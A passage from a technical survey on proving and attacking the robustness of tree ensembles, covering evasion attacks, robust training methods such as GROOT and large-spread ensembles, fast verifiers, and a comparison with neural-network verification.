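Veritas can also serve as an attack. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, ran Veritas and the leaf-swapping attack on XGBoost models for four datasets, with 10,000 inputs each. They succeeded equally often, and Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster. But in these tests Veritas only had to find an adversarial input within a fixed radius, while the leaf-swapping attack tries to minimize the distance.

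The adversarial inputs that Veritas finds this way are much farther away than the nearest ones, because it looks for the highest score in the region, which usually lies near the edge. The table compares Veritas with the MILP on XGBoost models of 50 trees. The times are for 10,000 inputs, and the distances are averages over the adversarial inputs found.

| Dataset | Radius | MILP time | Veritas time | MILP distance | Veritas distance |
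|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 0.1 | 9.9 min | 5.3 s | 0.018 | 0.094 |
| Higgs | 0.08 | 3.3 h | 20.4 s | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 23.9 min | 47.9 s | 0.006 | 0.289 |
| vehicle | 0.15 | 2.5 h | 19.4 min | 0.017 | 0.140 |

On MNIST, the Veritas distance is off by a factor of almost 50 as an estimate of $r^*$. Veritas can estimate $r^*$, but only by running inside a binary search or minimizing the distance directly.

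### Attacking the same model many times

Measuring a model's robustness means solving thousands of similar problems, and Cascioli and colleagues noticed that the solutions resemble each other. On MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the adversarial inputs. They therefore let the search change only the features changed most often in earlier adversarial inputs, and keep the rest fixed.

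Fixing a feature removes every split on it. In the example, if $x_2$ stays at 2.5, tree B always gives −1 and tree A has only two leaves left. The smaller ensemble scores −6 up to $x_1 = 3$, −1 up to 5, and +2 beyond. Any adversarial input for the smaller ensemble is also adversarial for the full one, but the full one can have others. At $L_\infty$ radius 2.75, only the full ensemble has an adversarial input, because an attacker can move both features.

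To choose the features, Cascioli and colleagues start with the 5% that are changed most often and test on 100 inputs how often the restricted search wrongly finds nothing. They add more features until they are 90% confident that this happens in fewer than 25% of cases, or until they reach 40% of the features. On average, they needed 17% of the features.

They tested two versions. One uses only the restricted search. The other runs the full search whenever the restricted one finds nothing or runs out of time. Over ten datasets, three types of ensemble, and both Veritas and the MILP, the restricted search was on average 9 times as fast as the full search, and the version with the fallback 4 times as fast. The gains varied widely:

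| Model and method | Full search | Restricted | With fallback | Wrongly found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, MNIST, MILP | 23.9 min | 3.4 min | 4.7 min | 4.0% |
| Robust forest, Fashion-MNIST, Veritas | 32.2 min | 53 s | 1.6 min | 1.6% |
| Random forest, roadsafety, Veritas | 40.6 min | 1.2 min | 13.0 min | 11.1% |
| Random forest, vehicle, Veritas | 42.8 min | 4.7 min | 38.9 min | 17.1% |

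In 7.5% of cases on average across all experiments, and 17.1% at most, the restricted search wrongly reported that no adversarial input existed. These rates exclude timeouts. On the vehicle forest, the search ran out of time on another 15.6% of the inputs and found an adversarial input for only 67.3% of the inputs that had one.

Missing some adversarial inputs matters little to someone who needs many of them for training. The version with the fallback is as reliable as the full search for measuring the share of inputs that are robust at a given radius. But neither version, with or without the fallback, is suitable for measuring $r^*$. On the XGBoost model for MNIST, the exact average distance was 0.006, but the version with the fallback gave 0.020, because the nearest adversarial input often requires changing a feature that the search had fixed.

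### What a failed attack shows

The attacks described so far read the trees, but many others only query the model. Some of these were designed for neural networks, whose outputs change gradually with the input. One of them, ZOO, nudges each feature, measures how the output changes, and uses these measurements to choose which direction to move. On a tree ensemble, a small nudge usually leaves the input in the same cell, so the output doesn't change. At $(2, 2.5)$ in the example, nudging either feature by 0.1 leaves the score at −6. ZOO would have no direction to follow, although an adversarial input lies just beyond distance 2.5.

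In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) measured the consequences on classifiers for phishing websites and malicious network traffic. They compared ZOO with two attacks that don't estimate gradients from small nudges. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, and HopSkipJump follows the boundary between the classes. The attack figures are accuracies averaged over limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, so a higher figure means the model looks more robust.

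| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | **0.362** |
| | random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | **0.793** |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | **0.299** |
| | random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | **0.184** |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | **0.460** |
| | random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | **0.482** |
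| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | **0.438** |
| | random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | **0.492** |

The XGBoost phishing model looks almost perfectly robust when tested with ZOO alone. Square Attack cut its average accuracy to 0.362 with 150 queries per input and limit, while ZOO used 980. Giving ZOO up to 200 steps instead of 20 didn't help on this model either. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison with five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost stayed between 0.53 and 0.58 on all four datasets.

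ZOO did better against random forests than against XGBoost models. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to smoother boundaries, but a forest's output is also constant within each cell. Their forests were deeper than their XGBoost models, so they probably had more thresholds, and a small change to the input would cross a threshold more often.

Square Attack was the strongest of the three attacks on every model, but its figures are only upper bounds on the accuracy under the worst possible changes. Rajhans and Khawarev tested 300 inputs per model (120 for HopSkipJump) and ran no verifier, so a stronger attack could lower the figures. Agreement between attacks doesn't show that the bounds are tight. On the UNSW-NB15 forest, ZOO and HopSkipJump both left the average accuracy above 0.8, but Square Attack lowered it to 0.184.

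## Can trees be trained so that robustness is easy to prove?

One can change how the model is trained instead of improving the verifier. Training can aim for a larger $r^*$, so that more inputs are safe at a given radius, or for a proof that takes less computation. These aims can conflict. When Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their digit model with adversarial boosting, the model became too difficult for their solver.

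### Choosing splits that survive an attack

At each node, an ordinary greedy tree learner tries the possible thresholds on every feature and keeps the split that best separates the classes. It ignores how close the training points are to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with ten points. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker could make every one wrong. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct whatever the attacker does.

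Their method therefore scores each split by its worst case:

$$\max_{j,\,\eta}\ \min_{I'}\ S(j, \eta, I').$$

Here $S$ is the usual score for a split on feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$, and $I'$ is any set made by moving each of the node's training points by at most $\varepsilon$ under $L_\infty$. Only points within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold on feature $j$ can change sides.

Suppose a node holds four negative and four positive points. A split on feature 1 separates them perfectly, but two negative and two positive points lie within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. The split's score is its information gain, which measures in bits how much knowing a point's side of the split reduces uncertainty about its class.

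| What the attacker does with the four near points | Left side | Right side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves them alone | 4 negative | 4 positive | 1.00 |
| moves them all right | 2 negative | 2 negative, 4 positive | 0.31 |
| moves them all left | 4 negative, 2 positive | 2 positive | 0.31 |
| makes them swap sides | 2 negative, 2 positive | 2 negative, 2 positive | **0** |

A split on feature 2 puts three negatives and one positive on the left and the rest on the right. No point is near the threshold, so the gain is 0.19 with or without an attack. An ordinary learner picks feature 1, while a robust learner picks feature 2.

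The $n$ points near the threshold can be arranged in $2^n$ ways, and finding the worst arrangement is NP-hard in general. For information gain, Chen and colleagues look for an arrangement that puts nearly the same share of each class on the left, since the split then has almost no information gain. For boosted trees, which use a different score, they try only the four moves in the table and keep the lowest result. This takes constant time per threshold, but it can overrate a split. If two negatives are fixed on each side and four positives lie just right of the threshold, each of the four moves gives an information gain of 0.31, but moving only two of the positives to the left would reduce it to 0.

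*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduces GROOT, a training method about 100 times as fast as TREANT, an earlier method that runs an iterative solver for every split. GROOT scores each split by its worst-case Gini impurity. Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws from the same side of a split have different classes.

Chen and colleagues used the exact MILP to test their boosting method on five two-class datasets. The distances are measured in $L_\infty$, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and averaged over the inputs that the model classifies correctly.

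| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ in training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Exact $r^*$, ordinary | Exact $r^*$, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

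The distance to the nearest adversarial input grew on every dataset, but accuracy on cod-rna fell by 8.5 points. Training with radius $\varepsilon$ doesn't make the model robust at that radius. On ijcnn1, the average $r^*$ is barely a third of $\varepsilon$.

The $L_\infty$ distance fell when Kantchelian and colleagues used adversarial boosting to harden a model with as many trees as the digit model. Robust splitting applies from the first tree, but Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial boosting leaves the earliest trees weak because they never see the adversarial inputs generated in later rounds.

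### Training against a provable bound

Robust splitting considers one split at a time and guarantees nothing about the finished ensemble. Andriushchenko and Hein instead minimize an upper bound on the training loss under attack. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) describes the bound as the sum of the maximum losses of the trees. The reason such a bound is valid is the same as for the crude verifier. For a training point of class $y$, which is +1 or −1,

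$$\min_{x'} \; y\,F(x') \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_{x'} \; y\,f_k(x').$$

The left side uses the same altered input for every tree, while the right side uses the worst input for each tree separately. So if a loss falls as $yF$ rises, its value at the right-hand sum is an upper bound on the loss under attack.

In the three-tree example at radius 2, the input $(2, 2.5)$ scores −6. The highest score within the radius is −1, but the crude sum is +2. For a negative point, the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{F})$ is 0.002 without an attack, 0.31 in the true worst case and 2.13 at the crude sum. Training on the last of these would push the crude sum down, and once it falls below 0, one pass through the trees proves the point robust. This kind of training can therefore make a model both robust and easy to verify, but it also penalizes models like this one, which are robust only because some leaves conflict.

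### Optimizing a whole tree at once

Greedy learners can fail even on simple data. Suppose the class is positive when exactly one of two features is high. Any single split leaves both sides about half positive and half negative, so no first split looks useful, even though a two-level tree fits the data perfectly.

Vos and Verwer's *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* presents ROCT, a method that uses a solver to choose all the splits and leaf classes of a tree together. It maximizes the number of training points that stay correctly classified under attack. A point counts as an error if it can reach any leaf of the wrong class within the attack radius, so the optimization problem can penalize such points directly, without a separate search for the attacker's best move. Vos and Verwer formulate the problem both as a MILP and as MaxSAT.

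Vos and Verwer compared single trees on eight datasets with three radii each, and allowed 30 minutes of training. The average accuracy under optimal attacks was 38.8% for ordinary trees, 69.2% for TREANT, 72.6% for GROOT and 73.5% for ROCT with a MILP solver that started from GROOT's tree. This version of ROCT led GROOT by less than a percentage point, though it also ranked better on average, and they say it clearly outperforms the heuristics. When the solver could prove a tree optimal, the heuristics often reached 95% of the optimal score.

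They also compute a limit on accuracy under attack that applies to every kind of model. If an attacker can move two points of different classes to the same place, no model can classify both correctly under attack. Under $L_\infty$ this happens whenever the points are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. A matching algorithm finds the largest number of such pairs that share no points, and every model misclassifies at least one point in each pair under attack. If 100 points contain 12 such pairs, no model can exceed 88% accuracy under attack on those points.

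### What robust training costs

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares these methods for ensembles on six datasets. It tunes every model for both accuracy and verified accuracy, and verifies it with the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues. The table shows median results for two of them, Ionosphere, with an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.04, and CIS Fraud, a payment fraud dataset, with a radius of 0.00015.

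| Training method | Ionosphere: accuracy / verified | Training time | CIS Fraud: accuracy / verified | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 92% / 83% | 0.15 s | 77% / 10% | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary GBDT | 85% / 80% | 0.19 s | 76% / 3% | 2.2 s |
| Forest, GROOT | 94% / 92% | 0.53 s | 77% / 76% | 2.5 s |
| Forest, Chen and colleagues' splits | 94% / 88% | 0.28 s | 76% / 73% | 2.2 s |
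| Forest, TREANT | 91% / 88% | 48 min | did not finish | |
| GBDT, Andriushchenko and Hein's bound | 92% / 90% | 36 s | 78% / 78% | 47 min |
| GBDT, Chen and colleagues' splits | 91% / 80% | 0.29 s | 74% / 41% | 3.1 s |

Training forests with GROOT or Chen and colleagues' splits took at most a few seconds and reduced accuracy very little here. TREANT took thousands of times as long on Ionosphere. The gain in verified accuracy on CIS Fraud is harder to interpret. The radius was chosen so that an attacker could break about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but the ordinary forest in this comparison lost 87% of them. Ionosphere has only about 70 test inputs, so the best methods differ by one or two of them.

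High verified accuracy can also be a sign of a poor model. A model that always predicts the most common class is perfectly robust, and according to the study, some of the ordinary GBDTs for CIS Fraud may have tended towards this behaviour.

None of these training methods was designed to speed up verification. Forests trained with GROOT or Chen and colleagues' splits were no easier to verify than ordinary forests, and took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Ordinary GBDTs took roughly a tenth as long to verify as the GROOT and Chen forests but were among the least robust models. GBDTs trained on Andriushchenko and Hein's bound were robust and often faster to verify than those forests, but took far longer to train. TREANT forests took about as long to verify as these GBDTs and even longer to train. The tuned models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the training method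 alone may not explain these differences.

### Keeping the trees from interfering

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* trains ensembles so that their robustness can be proved with little computation. Verification is hard because an attack on one tree can undo or rule out an attack on another. The paper removes these conflicts by restricting the thresholds. An ensemble is *large-spread* for radius $\varepsilon$ if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close together.

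Within radius $\varepsilon$ of an input, a feature can take values in an interval of width $2\varepsilon$. In a large-spread ensemble, this interval never contains thresholds from more than one tree, so changing a feature can affect at most one tree. Under $L_0$, a feature can change by any amount, so no two trees may test the same feature.

The three-tree example fails the condition at every radius because trees A and B both split $x_2$ at 4. Trees A and C split $x_1$ at 3 and 5, a gap of 2, so on their own they would satisfy the condition only for radii below 1.

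We can repair the example for radius 2 by moving tree B's thresholds from 4 and 5 to 9 and 10, and tree C's from 5 to 8. The smallest gap between different trees is then 5, which is more than $2 \times 2$. Inputs within distance 2 of $(2, 2.5)$ still reach all three leaves of tree A, but only the −1 leaf of tree B and the −2 leaf of tree C. The crude sum is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, and it is now exact because the input $(3.5, 2.5)$ attains it.

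But the repair changes the model. The input $(4, 6)$ used to score +1 and now scores −4, so it has moved to the negative class. A training algorithm has to find thresholds that are far enough apart and still fit the data.

### Checking one tree at a time

The verifier for large-spread forests, CARVE, assumes two classes and an odd number $m$ of trees with one vote each. For an input that the forest classifies correctly, it works as follows:

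1. For each tree, find the distance from $x$ to the nearest leaf that votes for the other class. If the tree already votes for that class, the distance is 0. Discard distances above $\varepsilon$.
2. If fewer than $(m+1)/2$ distances remain, the input is robust, because the attacker can't win a majority.
3. Otherwise, combine the $(m+1)/2$ smallest distances. The input is robust exactly when the result exceeds $\varepsilon$.

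The combined value is the largest of them under $L_\infty$, their sum under $L_0$ or $L_1$, and the square root of the sum of their squares under $L_2$.

Suppose a forest is large-spread for radius 4 and five of its trees vote for the current class. The smallest attack on each of these trees changes a single feature, by 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 respectively. The attacker must flip three of these votes, so the smallest attack on the forest has size 2 under $L_\infty$, 3 under $L_2$ and 5 under $L_1$. The input is therefore robust at radius 4 under $L_1$ but not under the other two norms.

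The result is exact for two reasons. First, the smallest attacks on different trees change different features, so the attacker can combine them and each will still work. Second, any attack that flips several trees splits into parts that change different features, one part per tree, and each part is at least as large as the smallest attack on its tree.

Finding the distances takes $O(N)$ time, where $N$ is the total number of nodes, and sorting them takes $O(m \log m)$, so the whole check takes $O(N + m \log m)$. For arbitrary forests, however, the same question is NP-complete.

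### Accuracy and speed of large-spread forests

The training program, LSE, selects trees from an ordinary forest and moves their thresholds. Selection alone didn't work in the paper's preliminary tests, where any two trees violated the condition because they used the same important features at similar thresholds. LSE first trains an ordinary forest with two to six times as many trees as the final forest will have, and picks one tree at random. It then repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds, it discards the tree and tries another. For larger forests, it can divide the features into groups and train a separate part of the forest on each.

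The table compares forests of 101 trees of depth 6 under $L_\infty$. Silva verified the ordinary forests with a limit of one second per input. Where the table gives a range, Silva left some inputs undecided. Both image datasets contain only two classes, and REWEMA is a malware dataset.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified, ordinary | Verified, large-spread |
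|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.005 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| webspam | 0.0002 | 94% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Verified accuracy was higher in every row of the table, although the condition was meant only to simplify the proof. An attacker needs to change the predictions of many trees, and can no longer change several by moving one feature.

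On REWEMA and webspam, the accuracy losses are serious. An ordinary forest with 25 trees of depth 4 reached 88% on REWEMA, so the restriction removed almost all the benefit of using a larger forest. On webspam at radius 0.0006, the large-spread forest with 101 trees had lower accuracy (85% against 89%) and lower verified accuracy (82% against 85%) than one with 25 smaller trees.

Verification became much faster. CARVE checked the whole MNIST test set at radius 0.015 in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. On the ordinary forest, Silva took four hours with limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB per image, and failed on 190 images. With ten minutes per image, 166 were still undecided. Because the two tools ran on different models, the comparison measures the combined effect of the restriction and the new algorithm. Under $L_\infty$, the restriction probably explains most of the speedup, because Silva's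 first step, adding up intervals, should already give exact vote totals on a large-spread forest.

Training time offsets some of the time saved in verification. LSE took at most 145 seconds for forests of 75 trees, but 31 minutes for the 101-tree webspam forest at the largest radius. Each model needs to be trained only once, however many inputs there are to verify.

### Which distances stay easy for boosted trees

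In a voting forest, each flipped tree changes one vote, so the attacker always picks the trees that take the smallest perturbations to flip. In a boosted ensemble, attacking a tree that requires a larger perturbation may change the score much more than attacking one that requires a small perturbation. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the large-spread condition to this case.

Under $L_\infty$ the problem stays easy. An attacker can reach any leaf within the radius, and choosing a leaf in one tree doesn't restrict the choice in another. The verifier adds up each tree's highest reachable leaf value (or the lowest, for a positive input). This simple sum is exact and takes $O(N)$ time to compute.

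Under $L_1$, $L_2$ and other $L_p$ norms with whole-number $p$, the changes share a budget, and verification is NP-hard. The knapsack example with three stumps shows the difficulty: each stump tests its own feature, so the ensemble is already large-spread. The paper solves the problem with dynamic programming. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of reaching leaf $j$ of tree $i$, and $g_{ij}$ the resulting change in the score towards the other class. The largest total change from the first $i$ trees with budget $q$ is

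$$M_i(q) = \max\Big( M_{i-1}(q),\ \max_{j:\, c_{ij} \le q} \big[\, M_{i-1}(q - c_{ij}) + g_{ij} \,\big] \Big).$$

The first option leaves tree $i$ alone, and the second uses part of the budget to reach the tree's best leaf within that budget. The costs must be whole numbers, so the verifier multiplies them by a power of 10, and each extra decimal place makes the calculation ten times as long. Rounding the costs down and the budget up saves time and keeps the verifier sound, but it can cause false alarms.

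The paper also claims that the problem is NP-hard under $L_0$, but the proof has a gap. For each number in the original problem, the proof creates as many features as the number's value, so a 20-digit number would need more than $10^{19}$ features. The paper's own algorithm takes polynomial time under $L_0$, because the budget never needs to exceed the number of features that the trees test. The problem for large-spread boosted trees is therefore easy under $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ and hard under the norms in between, as it is for stumps.

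To train these models, the paper modifies LightGBM, a popular boosting library. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use one too close to it on the same feature. The table shows the results for the largest radius tested under each norm. A range again means that the verifier (Silva for $L_\infty$, a MILP for the other norms) ran out of time on some inputs. The limit here was ten seconds per input.

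| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified, ordinary | Verified, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| | $L_0$, 3 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| | $L_1$, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| | $L_0$, 3 | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| | $L_1$, 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% |
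| webspam | $L_\infty$, 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
| | $L_0$, 3 | 99% | 96% | unknown | 79% |
| | $L_1$, 0.004 | 99% | 96% | unknown | 89% |

The restriction doesn't always make boosted models more robust. On Fashion-MNIST under $L_1$, the ordinary model has higher verified accuracy. Several of the ranges are too wide to settle the comparison, but the large-spread models have exact figures in every row.

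A separate test on 500 inputs compared the new verifier on large-spread models with Silva and the MILP on ordinary models of the same size. The new verifier never took more than 13 seconds. On webspam at the largest $L_\infty$ radius, it took 4 seconds and Silva took 36 minutes. Under $L_0$, it took 2 seconds and the MILP took 15 minutes. On MNIST under $L_\infty$, where Silva was already fast, the restriction saved no time.

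### Does the restriction cost too much accuracy?

The losses reach 10 percentage points for voting forests but only 3 for boosted models. The paper suggests that boosted models lose less because each new tree compensates for the weaknesses of the earlier ones. The training methods also differ, since the boosting method rules out forbidden thresholds before it chooses a split, while LSE shifts thresholds after the trees have been fitted.

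These results come from favourable conditions, however, because the radii are small and every dataset has at least 254 features. On a feature that runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.015 leaves room for thresholds from up to 34 trees, but a radius of 0.2 leaves room for only three. Chen and colleagues trained a diabetes model with 20 trees and eight features at a radius of 0.2. To be large-spread, it could use each feature in at most three trees, so its trees could use at most 1.2 features each on average. Neither paper on large-spread ensembles tests a dataset with so few features, although such datasets are common in the tabular applications where tree ensembles are most popular.

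## How does verifying tree ensembles compare with verifying neural networks?

The large majority of formal methods for machine learning verify neural networks, as Urban and Miné point out in their review. A network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result $z$. Verifiers most often deal with the ReLU, which returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. One can ask the same questions about a network as about a tree ensemble, but the best methods for answering them differ.

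### Boxes against polyhedra

A ReLU neuron is *active* if $z$ is above 0 and *inactive* otherwise. If we fix which neurons are active, every layer is linear, and so is the whole network. The inputs that share one pattern of active neurons form a polyhedron. Its faces are flat, like those of a box, but they can be tilted.

A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ activation patterns. For 300 neurons that is $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, the same as the number of ways to pick one leaf from each of 100 trees with eight leaves. In both cases many combinations match no input, but finding out which ones do is much easier for trees.

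| | Tree ensemble | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a region | box | polyhedron |
| Score within a region | constant | linear |
| Score at the edge of a region | jumps | continuous |
| Test whether a region exists | compare the ends of intervals | solve a linear program |
| $L_\infty$ distance to the other class within a region | largest gap in any feature | solve a linear program |

Rounding causes more trouble for neural networks because their scores are continuous. At a network's nearest adversarial input, the score is 0 or arbitrarily close to 0, so a tiny numerical error can change the class. In the three-tree example, the score jumps from −3 at (3, 5) to +1 at (3.001, 5.001), which is a larger change than any plausible rounding error.

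### 3-SAT as a network

Exact verification is NP-complete for both kinds of model. For neural networks, the SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a 3-SAT problem with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses as a network with one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ neurons. The benchmark is part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers whose latest results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

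One construction of this size gives each clause a neuron. For the clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", the neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (a + (1 - b) + c)\big).$$

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, each clause's neuron is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

But a network also accepts an input of 0.5, and setting every variable to 0.5 makes all of these neurons 0, whether or not the problem has a solution. The network therefore needs two more neurons per variable to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms, and the verifier has to look for an input that keeps it at 0. Kantchelian and colleagues' trees don't need this extra check, because a split at 0.5 turns every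 number into true or false.

The benchmark contains 100 random problems with up to 100 variables, and half of the problems have a solution. Four of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition solved all of them, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. As with trees, NP-completeness is a poor predictor of how long a particular problem takes.

### One neuron, three methods

Consider a network with a single ReLU neuron and the score

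$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - x_1 - 1.5.$$

At $(0, 0)$ the score is −1.5, so the class is negative. We want to prove that it stays negative within $L_\infty$ radius 1, where both features range from −1 to 1. Let $z = x_1 + x_2$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

Interval arithmetic fails here. Since $z$ lies between −2 and 2, $h$ is at most 2, and $-x_1$ is at most 1, so the upper bound on the score is $2 + 1 - 1.5 = +1.5$. But the two terms can't reach their maximums at the same input, because $h = 2$ requires $x_1 = 1$ and $-x_1 = 1$ requires $x_1 = -1$. The crude sum for trees fails because of the same kind of conflict.

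**Reluplex**, an SMT solver from 2017, starts by treating $z$ and $h$ as separate variables and setting aside the condition that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The other conditions are linear, so the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, can look for values that satisfy them along with $F > 0$. It might find $x = (-1, 1)$, $z = 0$ and $h = 1$, which gives a score of +0.5. This breaks the ReLU condition, because $h$ should be 0. Reluplex then changes $z$ or $h$ to repair it and adjusts the other variables. If the same neuron keeps causing trouble, the solver splits the problem into two cases:

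- The neuron is active, so $h = z$ and the score is $x_2 - 1.5$, which is at most −0.5.
- The neuron is inactive, so $h = 0$ and the score is $-x_1 - 1.5$, which is also at most −0.5.

Neither case allows a positive score, so the region is safe. Reluplex saves time on larger networks because it can often finish without splitting on every neuron.

**A MILP** gives the neuron a binary variable $p$, which is 1 if the neuron is active. If $z$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

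$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,p, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - p).$$

With $p = 1$ they force $h = z$, and with $p = 0$ they force $h = 0$. The constants $l$ and $u$ switch constraints on and off, which is what Kantchelian and colleagues managed to avoid in their program for trees. The relaxation lets $p$ be a fraction, and eliminating $p$ leaves

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

Together with $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, this confines $(z, h)$ to a triangle. The triangle is smaller when $l$ and $u$ are closer to the true range of $z$, so it helps to compute tight bounds on every neuron before solving the program.

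**Linear bound propagation**, the method behind a series of verifiers called CROWN, uses one edge of the triangle at a time and needs no solver. In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so $h \le (z + 2)/2$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$F(x) \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} - x_1 - 1.5 = -0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the features, so it is easy to maximize over a box. Setting $x_1$ to −1 and $x_2$ to 1 gives a bound of +0.5, which is tighter than the interval bound because $x_1$ partly cancels out. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces each neuron by a line, layer by layer, until only the input features remain. For a neuron that lowers the score, the verifier uses a line below the ReLU. Any line $h \ge \alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, and the α-CROWN version adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound.

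The bound of +0.5 still doesn't prove safety, so the verifier has to branch. Splitting on the neuron gives the same two cases as in Reluplex, and each has a bound of −0.5:

| Method | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|
| Intervals | +1.5 |
| Linear bound | +0.5 |
| Linear bounds after splitting on the neuron | −0.5 |
| True maximum | −0.5 |

Here each case is safe over the whole square, but the verifier usually also has to use the sign of $z$, which is positive in one case and negative in the other. β-CROWN does this without a solver. In the active case, adding $\beta z$ with $\beta \ge 0$ can't lower the score $F$, so any upper bound on $F + \beta z$ is also an upper bound on $F$. The verifier then looks for the $\beta$ that gives the lowest bound. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many subproblems at once.

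Around $(3, 3)$, the same radius keeps $z$ between 4 and 8, so the neuron is always active and its linear bound is exact. The verifier doesn't need to split such a neuron, called *stable*, just as it doesn't need to split on a tree threshold outside the radius.

### Why steps defeat linear bounds

Chen and colleagues note that verification techniques for networks don't directly apply to trees, because trees are step functions. The difficulty already appears with a single threshold, such as a step that returns 0 for $z \le 0$ and 1 for $z > 0$. The table compares this step with the ReLU, using the best straight line above the ReLU. No line above the step has a smaller error than the one in the last column.

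| Range of $z$ | Largest error for the ReLU | Largest error for the step, at least |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |

The error of a linear bound on a ReLU shrinks with the input range. A linear upper bound on a step function has an error of at least 1 whenever the threshold is inside the range, because a line that is at least 1 just above the threshold must also be at least 1 at the threshold, where the step is still 0. A smaller radius therefore steadily tightens the bounds for a network, but it tightens those for a tree only when a threshold falls out of range.

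The relaxed MILP for trees has a related weakness because it allows split variables to be fractions. A solution can move the input a tenth of the way to a new interval and get a tenth of the change in score, although the real model's output doesn't change until the input crosses the threshold. This helps explain why the relaxation gave less than a third of the exact distance on every dataset Chen and colleagues tested.

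Neural networks that contain step functions seem to cause similar trouble. The 2026 competition included three binarised networks for traffic signs, whose neurons output only +1 or −1. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 claims that a network was robust around a given image. No tool proved any of the claims, but the other nine may also be false.

### Why overlapping regions don't help inside a network

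Checking boxes in pairs is enough for trees, but it fails for regions with tilted sides, such as $x_1 + x_2 > 2$. Neurons in the first layer have active regions of this kind, so it may be impossible for three neurons to be active together even though any two of them can be. A verifier therefore has to check all three at once, as a linear program does.

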